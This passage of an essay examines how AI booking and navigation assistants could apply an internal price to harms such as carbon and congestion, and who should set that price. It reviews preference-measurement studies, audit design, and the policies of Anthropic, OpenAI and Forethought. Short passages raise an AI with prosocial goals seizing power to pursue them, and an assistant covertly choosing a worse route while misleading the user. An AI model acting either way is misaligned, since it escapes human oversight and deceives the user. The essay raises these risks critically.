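Order affects agents that shop as well as models that answer surveys. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) placed agents in a simulated online shop and found that they responded to prices and ratings, but that a product's position on the page also greatly affected how often they selected it. The preferred positions differed between models. Telling an agent that the user was price-sensitive made it respond more strongly to price, but position still affected its choices.

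Even a modest position effect can outweigh a carbon price. Suppose listing a flight first affects a model's choice as much as a $10 discount. If two flights differ by 40 kilograms of emissions, the measured carbon price will be $250 a tonne too high when the cleaner flight is first and $250 too low when it is second. Averaging results from both orders removes most of this error from the measurement, but the order still affects which flights the model books for real users.

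Sometimes the calculation doesn't produce a meaningful price. In the hotel study by Reusens and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room. Under some prompts, a higher price seemed to make a room more attractive, so the estimated values were negative. The researchers treat those values as a failure of the method, not a preference. An audit of carbon prices needs the same rule and should report "no measurable price" when the method fails.

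The problem persists in newer and more capable models. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked for the most the user would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another. If a model's answers to the first question are $400 for one flight and $360 for another, and both have the same fare, its answer to the second should be $40.

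The answers often disagreed. The first column of figures shows the typical error for flights after the researchers fitted the best single set of values to each model's answers. The second converts that error into a carbon price for two flights that differ by 100 kilograms. The last counts the comparisons, across all three kinds of purchase, in which the answers to the two questions clearly favoured opposite options.

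| Model | Typical error on flights | Equivalent carbon price | Reversals out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $7.70 | $77 a tonne | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $10.90 | $109 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | $14.60 | $146 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $16.90 | $169 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18.10 | $181 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18.40 | $184 | 1 |

These errors were at most 5% of the average fare, which would be tolerable for many purposes. But at EPA's price, 100 kilograms of carbon dioxide is worth only $19, so an error of $15 can hide most of it. The measurement is more precise when the flights differ more in emissions. If they differed by a tonne, the same errors would shift the price by only $8 to $18 a tonne. The result would then describe only long-haul trips, and the auditor would have to check separately whether the model applied the same price to short ones.

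### Exchange rates between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed a more general way to recover a model's trade-offs. They show a model two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and require it to choose one. They repeat this for many pairs, in both orders, and fit a score to each outcome. The scores have some random noise, so the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

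*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is the variance of its noise, and Φ converts the result into a probability. To compare quantities of different goods, they fit a curve for each good *X*:

*U*(*N* units of *X*) = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

When two quantities have equal scores, their ratio is an exchange rate. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same score as one Japanese life, though its reply to a direct question may be that it favours no country.

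The same method could price carbon by comparing sums of money with tonnes avoided, but the price per tonne could vary with the quantity because of the curve. If *a* is half as large for carbon as for money, 100 times as much carbon is worth only ten times as much money. A model that valued one tonne at $200 would then value 100 tonnes at $2,000, or $20 a tonne, and 10 kilograms at $20, or $2,000 a tonne. A correct price would be constant, because each tonne does about the same damage. An auditor should therefore test quantities similar to those in real bookings, not extrapolate from a curve.

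The exchange rates also depend on the form of the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries. It again valued lives in some countries more than in others when it had to answer on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. They conclude that the unequal values may reflect the question format rather than a stable bias.

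This is a strong objection to claims about what a model values, but a weaker one to an audit of bookings. An assistant has to buy one ticket or the other, so a forced choice is closer to its real task than a survey with a neutral option. The objection still matters because, if the model has no real preference, small details such as the order of the options may decide the purchase, and the provider can't rely on the measured price in a new setting.

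A neutral option can also change how closely a model's general statements match its choices. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the values they favoured in specific dilemmas. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removed many weak preferences, and for Llama 3.1 405B the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models chose them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

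Averaging a model's choices may also hide inconsistencies among them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences, and that the largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in under 1% of sampled triples. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven smaller open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas and factual comparisons, and found inconsistencies that random noise around a single ranking could not explain. These persisted even when the wording and order stayed fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better, as if the model used different rankings on different runs.

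None of those tasks involved carbon, but the same pattern would make an average carbon price misleading. If a model applied $50 a tonne on half its runs and $350 on the other half, an auditor who reported only the average would put the price at $200, close to EPA's figure, although the model never applied that price. The full set of choices would reveal the split, because for a 100-kilogram saving the model would pick the cleaner ticket half the time whether it cost $10 or $30 more. A model that always applied $200 would stop picking the cleaner ticket once it cost more than around $20 extra.

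### Agreement with the user

A model may also choose the cleaner flight because it infers that the user would like it. Kunkel and colleagues tested three models with six professional roles, including a chief financial officer, a scientist and an employee of an environmental and social justice group. They assigned the role to the model in some prompts ("You are the CFO") and to the user in others ("I am the CFO"). The table shows how far the model's environmental attitudes moved on average, measured as a distance on two 0-to-10 scales.

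| Model | Model has the role | User has the role |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

These shifts are large, since the 31 models' ordinary scores all lay between about 6 and 10. The role of an economically liberal politician tended to lower the scores, and the role at the campaign group raised them. Claude's scores shifted more when the user claimed a role than when the prompt assigned one to Claude. The experiment measured attitudes, which correlated only weakly with carbon prices, so the size of any shift in price remains uncertain. But an auditor who mentions working for an environmental group could easily mistake the model's agreement for a carbon price that it applies to everyone.

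Some of this adjustment is appropriate. Arunasalam and colleagues argue that an assistant should follow the values of the particular user it serves, not copy the proportion of people who would choose each option. A user who asks for low emissions benefits from a cleaner flight, and the score should count that as a benefit to the user. But the internal price for harm to strangers should not depend on the user's opinions. If it falls just because the user mentions a job in finance, the assistant is weighting harm to strangers by a guess about the user's politics.

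The auditor can't fully separate these two effects by looking at choices alone, because a cleaner booking looks the same in either case. The auditor can start with requests that reveal nothing about the user, then add the user's job, and finally add an explicit wish about emissions. The provider needs to explain any change that appears when the job is added, while a change that appears with the explicit wish is what the user asked for.

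### What an audit would need

An audit should test the whole assistant, with its normal instructions, search tools and memory of past conversations. A model that applies a carbon price of $200 a tonne when it is given both emissions figures will apply no price if its search tool leaves them out. The auditor should therefore include some requests that require the assistant to look up the emissions.

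In the core of the audit, the model chooses between options that differ only in fare and emissions, with implied carbon prices from well below to well above the official estimates. Testing seven price gaps in both orders, with three wordings and 15 repetitions, takes 630 choices for each route, which a provider can easily afford. Ford and colleagues made 4,500 calls to each model. Some options should be worse on both fare and emissions, to catch models that aren't making a trade-off. The auditor should also repeat part of the test in other languages and with different amounts of carbon.

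A test for double counting would present the same pair of flights twice, once with no carbon charge and once with a statement that the fare already includes one. If the assistant handles public prices correctly, it should pay less to avoid the emissions in the second case. The auditor should also compare the results with a sample of real bookings, because artificial pairs are much simpler than a page of search results.

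The report should give the average price, the range of prices across wordings and users, and how often the assistant's choice would differ from the one that the provider's published price implies. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, since small changes in design can produce very different results. This matters even more when a provider audits itself, because it could try several wordings and publish only the result that made it look best. Any update to the model or its instructions can change the price, so the provider would have to repeat the audit after each one.

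### Training a model to a target price

If the measured price is wrong, the easiest correction is to write the right one into the assistant's instructions, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away. They cite earlier work in which such prompts improved agreement by about 23% when they covered three values but only about 4% when they covered six. A single carbon price may be easier to follow than 16 ranked values, but a provider would have to test that.

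Training can change a model's trade-offs more directly. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, simulated by language models playing people drawn from US census data. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training targeted a broad set of preferences rather than a price, but a provider could adapt it by generating thousands of pairs of options, labelling which option in each pair is better at a carbon price of $190 a tonne, and training the model on those labels.

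High agreement would not guarantee that a model applies the right price. Suppose the test pairs have break-even prices spread evenly between zero and $2,000 a tonne. A model that applied $378 instead of $190 would choose wrongly only on the 9.4% of pairs with break-even prices between those two figures. It would score 90.6%, the same as the model trained on the assembly, while applying twice the intended price. The provider should therefore concentrate its test pairs near the target and include kinds of purchase that were absent from training. It could also leave the arithmetic to a planner that contains the price, and use the audit to check that the model books what the planner recommends.

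## Anthropic's constitution and the alternatives: who sets the weights

Somebody has to choose a target price before a provider can train a model to it. The companies that build assistants currently make that choice, mostly without stating a number. Governments, citizens' panels or the people harmed could make it instead.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic wants Claude to take into account physical, psychological, financial and societal harms to outsiders. If a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties or society, Claude should try to do whatever is most beneficial, like a contractor who builds what the client wants but obeys the safety codes that protect other people.

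The constitution lists factors that affect how much a harm should weigh, including its probability, its severity, the number of people affected, whether they consented and whether Claude's action makes any difference, but it gives none of them a numerical weight. If one more car on a bridge delays 600 drivers by a second each, the number of people counts against crossing, the tiny severity counts in favour, and Claude has to judge the balance. With an internal price, Claude would instead multiply the number of drivers by the delay and by a price per second.

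The factor about how much difference Claude's help makes could remove the weight altogether. A commuter can get the bridge route from another app, so Claude might conclude that recommending it adds almost no harm. But if every assistant reasoned this way, the bridge would still fill up.

Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for choices it makes on its own than for those a user requests. If a user says "take me to work", Claude chooses the route, so the delay it causes other people should count for more than if the user had said "take me over the bridge". The delay is the same in both cases, but a user who names the bridge probably has a reason to want it.

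Other parts of the constitution limit how a provider could use a price. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to moralise, cite unlikely harms or quietly do a worse job than it could. Claude can decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but it has to be open about declining. An assistant that chose a slower route to benefit other drivers and let the user think it was the fastest would break this rule.

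Anthropic decides when to change the constitution. It expects to revise the document and asks current Claude models for feedback on it, but gives users and the public no formal vote. It may also train Claude on narrower guidelines, some of which it doesn't plan to publish widely, and one of those could include a carbon price. The guidelines have to be consistent with the constitution, but the constitution gives no numbers, so a price of either $10 or $1,000 a tonne could be consistent with it.

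### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, is more restrictive. The assistant may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, not others such as raising revenue for OpenAI or enforcing morality. It should never act directly to benefit humanity unless someone explicitly tells it to.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions for a very large number of people.

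OpenAI still gives strangers some protection by telling the assistant to minimise side effects and to prefer approaches that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. But its examples of side effects are things like spending money, sending emails and deleting files, and a seat on a plane doesn't disrupt anyone in that sense.

In the Model Spec's travel example, the assistant confirms the dates, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before booking a trip to London. These numbers all concern the user. OpenAI wants such agreements to cover acceptable side effects and the trade-offs between them, so the assistant could also confirm a carbon price before booking.

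The Model Spec therefore stops a model from inventing an internal price but doesn't stop anyone from instructing it to use one. The effect of that instruction depends on who can override it. OpenAI's "root" rules bind everybody and rank above instructions from OpenAI, an app's developer and the user, in that order. Guidelines rank lowest, and a model can set them aside if the context suggests the user would want that. A price set as a guideline would stop applying whenever a user seemed to be in a hurry. A price set at the user level would apply until someone explicitly turned it off, which is a better default for a price meant to protect other people.

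These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the rules on side effects or extra goals. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group from across the company approves the final text. The public can comment, and the September 2025 update included several improvements based on public input, but OpenAI decides what to adopt.

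### Should an assistant be a good citizen?

Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that both companies should go further. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, wants models to have "proactive prosocial drives" as well as refusing harmful requests. These drives are tendencies to help people other than the user, even if this slightly disadvantages the user. One example is a city planner who points out the flood risk at a new housing development without being asked. As AI systems take over more decisions, Forethought expects many small acts like this to have a very large combined effect.

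The first objection is that companies could impose their own values on everyone else. Forethought answers that companies should choose uncontroversial drives and publish them. To decide which drives are uncontroversial, it suggests asking all users how they would want models to behave in every situation, including when other people are using the models.

This test gives a clear result for congestion. In the two-road example, each commuter would like everyone else's assistant to price delay and their own to ignore it. If they had to choose one rule for all assistants, they would choose to price delay, because doing so cuts the average trip from 60 minutes to 45. The test works less well for carbon, since many of the people harmed are not users and some are not yet born.

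A reader replied that no social drive is uncontroversial, because every one is an ethical constraint and people dispute all ethical constraints. This overstates the disagreement about whether effects on others should count, since few people would defend giving no weight to delays imposed on strangers. The objection is much more convincing when applied to how much they should count. Two people can agree that an assistant should be considerate and still want weights that differ by a factor of ten.

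Forethought also considers the risk that an AI with social goals would seize power to achieve them. An assistant with the goal of reducing traffic, for example, might try to gain control over the roads. Forethought therefore prefers virtues, rules and simple heuristics to goals, and would rank all three below honesty and human oversight. People, helped by separate AI systems, would work out in advance which drives do the most good, so the deployed assistant wouldn't have to.

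An internal price that only ranks the options for one trip fits this advice well, because someone else has already reasoned about the consequences and the assistant gains nothing by acting outside the task. A training reward for reducing a city's congestion over several months would be much closer to the kind of goal Forethought wants to avoid.

Social drives can also make misbehaviour harder to recognise, because a model caught acting against its instructions might have been trying to help society. Misbehaviour is easier to recognise when the assistant is given a published price for emissions instead of a general virtue. If that price is $190 a tonne and the assistant pays $60 extra on a booking to avoid 100 kilograms of emissions, it has acted as if the price were $600 a tonne, so the published price can't explain its choice.

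Other replies questioned whether the drives belong inside the model. If society wants an AI to check every housing plan for overlooked risks, a law could require that check. One reader doubted that current training can produce drives that switch on only in the right situations. In that reader's small simulations, models trained to follow instructions were broadly cooperative everywhere, though the runs were too few to prove much. A planner with an explicit price would avoid the problem of training drives to be selective.

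### Developers

The best argument for letting developers set the weights is that they know the most and can act fastest. A navigation company sees millions of trips, can test a penalty on real roads and can correct a mistake the next day. It also has to implement the penalty even if someone else chooses it.

The main objection to letting developers set the price is that they profit from keeping users. Users can often get faster trips by switching to an app that doesn't price congestion, so a provider has a commercial reason to set the price too low. Anthropic describes Claude as central to its commercial success and says that a wiser civilisation would develop AI under less commercial pressure. It tells Claude not to favour Anthropic's interests when helping users, and OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company, but these rules don't constrain the staff who would choose the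 price.

Microsoft has priced its own carbon emissions since 2012, when it began charging its divisions an internal fee. It raised the fee to $15 a tonne in 2019. In 2020 it extended the fee to its suppliers' emissions, at a lower rate at first, and in 2022 it raised the rate for business travel to $100 a tonne. The charge for 100 kilograms of emissions from a business flight is therefore $10, about half the $19 implied by EPA's figure of $190 a tonne.

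Microsoft's total emissions were about 29% higher in 2023 than in 2020, largely because its suppliers were producing the materials and equipment for new data centres. Emissions might have grown even more without its internal carbon fee, so the increase doesn't prove that the fee failed. But Microsoft initially charged its lowest rate on the emissions that later grew the most, and a low fee was unlikely to stop it from building data centres it expected to be very profitable. The weight an assistant gives to external harms would be easier to keep low, because it wouldn't be charged to any division or appear in any budget.

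### Governments

Governments have the best claim to set the weights. Voters can remove them, courts can review their decisions, and they can impose the same price on every provider, so that no company loses customers because its assistant accounts for harm to others. They already set tolls and publish values for travel time and air pollution.

But official figures can change with an election or disappear, as the American carbon price did. A government could also use internal prices to avoid a public argument. Drivers can see a toll and campaign against it, whereas a price inside an assistant could redirect just as many of them without appearing on any bill. A law that requires assistants to use an official price should therefore also require them to show it to users.

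### Citizens' panels

Panels have already helped write rules for a model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative of the population, who proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with the one Anthropic had written.

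They then trained one model on each constitution. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The experiment showed that public input can shape a working model without making it less capable.

Participants could agree with a statement, disagree or pass, but they could not say how much of a user's time the model should give up to save a stranger a minute. Suppose two people both agree that an assistant should consider other drivers, but one would price those drivers' delay at 5 cents a minute and the other at 30. Because the break-even price for the bridge is 15 cents, they want different routes even though they cast the same vote.

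A panel could name prices directly, and the provider could use the median. Suppose five people choose 0, 5, 10, 30 and 60 cents a minute. The median is 10 cents and the mean is 21. If the last person says $10 instead to pull the result up, the mean rises to $2.09 but the median stays at 10 cents. With the median, nobody gains by exaggerating, as long as each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own figure.

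For carbon, a panel would do better to decide how much future people's welfare should count than to guess the damage from a tonne of emissions. Its answer could settle the choice between Germany's figures of €350 and €1,000 a tonne, which depend on that judgement, while experts do the climate modelling. The strongest objection is that a panel represents only the people it is drawn from, so a thousand Americans can't speak for Bangladeshi farmers. Whoever pays for the panel also usually chooses the questions.

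### Bargaining between agents

The people harmed could also set the price themselves. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make this practical. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on Coase's point that people can settle a harm privately if transaction costs are low enough, and on Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners lack individuals' local knowledge.

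In Krier's main example, a family has a child with asthma, and their agent asks a high price for diesel trucks to use their street. A delivery company's agent sees this price when it plans a route, then either pays the family and their neighbours or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices. Krier would use automatic escrow and reputation systems to enforce small deals, with courts as a fallback.

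This has an advantage over an internal price because the victims receive the money. It also reflects how much a particular family minds the fumes, which a national average can't do.

Bargaining works less well for very small harms. On the bridge, one more car costs the 600 drivers already there $3.00 in total. Suppose the commuter has a right to cross. The drivers would have to offer her at least $1.80 to take the ring road: $1.20 for her extra time and 60 cents to outbid the ring-road drivers, who would rather keep her off their road. That leaves a gain of $1.20, or 0.2 cents for each driver on the bridge. The bargain isn't worth making if each driver's agent costs more than that to run. Krier expects a negotiation that now costs $10,000 in legal fees to cost pennies, but even one penny per driver would be five times the gain. A navigation app can calculate one price for everybody at much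 lower cost.

Larger groups also have a problem with people who hold out for more. Krier suggests that homeowners who might accept a new building could each privately state the lowest payment they would accept. Software would combine these figures into a single offer that pays everyone the same amount. He argues that nobody would gain by overstating their minimum.

Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000, and the project is worth $150,000 to the developer. The project should go ahead, because the owners' losses total only $90,000. But if every owner must be paid the $60,000 that the third requires, the total is $180,000 and the project fails. The third owner also has a reason to inflate their figure, because it sets everyone's payment. Paying each owner their own stated minimum would cost $90,000, but it would give all three a reason to exaggerate.

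Krier's remedy is to charge people who repeatedly ask for very high prices, for example through a tax on the value they claim. This would discourage bluffing, but the people who really suffer the most, such as the family with the asthmatic child, would also pay the most.

Another concern is that richer people could have better agents, so Krier proposes public vouchers to help poorer people get capable ones too. But people with equally good agents can still have very different amounts of money, and Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute simply because the farmer needs cash. He would let communities decide some questions by equal votes instead of payments, but someone still has to choose those questions.

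Bargaining also needs an agreed starting point. If the drivers on the bridge have a right not to be delayed, the commuter has to compensate them, and if she has a right to cross, they have to pay her not to. She takes the ring road in both cases, but different people end up with the money. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics, so governments would still make the most important choice in his proposal.

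Bargaining is a poor way to price carbon because people not yet born have no agents. A court could appoint one, but that agent would need to know how much future people's losses count today. Somebody would have to choose between a price like €350 and one like €1,000 before the bargaining began.

In their 2025 paper *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Peyman Shahidi, John Horton and colleagues are more cautious about how agents will affect markets. They expect agents to make searching, negotiating and enforcing contracts much cheaper, and to make new kinds of market possible. But they also expect problems such as markets flooded with automated requests and prices that are harder to compare, and they leave open whether people will be better off overall. One of Krier's readers made a related point that the effort of applying for a job used to show that a candidate was serious, but AI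 has made it easy to send hundreds of applications. Similarly, if complaining about a truck takes no effort, a complaint no longer shows that anybody minds.

### Publication, appeal, audit and revision

These arrangements also differ in how people can check and change the result.

| Who sets the price | Publication | Appeal | Audit | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Voluntary | Users can complain or leave | Possible if the price is public | At any time |
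| Government | Normally public, with reasons | Courts and elections | Possible against the official figure | Often slow, but an election can reverse it |
| Citizens' panel | Questions and votes can be public | A new panel | Possible against the panel's figure | At fixed intervals |
| Bargaining agents | Each deal has a price, which may be private | Courts, for broken deals | Needs records of the deals | Continuous |
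| Good-citizen drives | In words, without a number | Same as for the developer | Difficult | New instructions or training |

Publication matters most, because the other checks depend on it. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or intended, and the same is true of an internal price. Users who see "$190 a tonne" can object to the figure or to how the assistant used it, which they can't do if they see only a promise to control side effects.

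*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. Tests like these can't measure a weight that nobody has written down. If the price were published, the developer could add the paired choices that an audit of carbon prices would use, and outsiders could run the same tests. They could also check any harm budget the provider has adopted.

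Appeal is the weakest point of the current arrangement. A user who dislikes a price can change the settings or switch assistants, but a resident whose street fills with diverted cars may not know which company sent them. A provider could give non-users a way to report such harms, publish its responses and let an independent reviewer order a correction. For diverted traffic, that reviewer could be the city's transport department, which already hears similar complaints.

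Several parties can also share the work of setting a price. The provider is best placed to estimate how much delay or pollution an option causes. Local governments can set the value of harms to their own residents. For carbon, a panel from many countries could choose the time preference and the equity weights, and climate economists could calculate the resulting price. Users could then override the result for a particular trip, as they can already ignore a recommended route.

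The provider would still have to put the price into the assistant, and could refuse a figure that would drive away too many customers. It should therefore commit in advance to adopting the panel's figure, or to publishing its reasons for using a different one.
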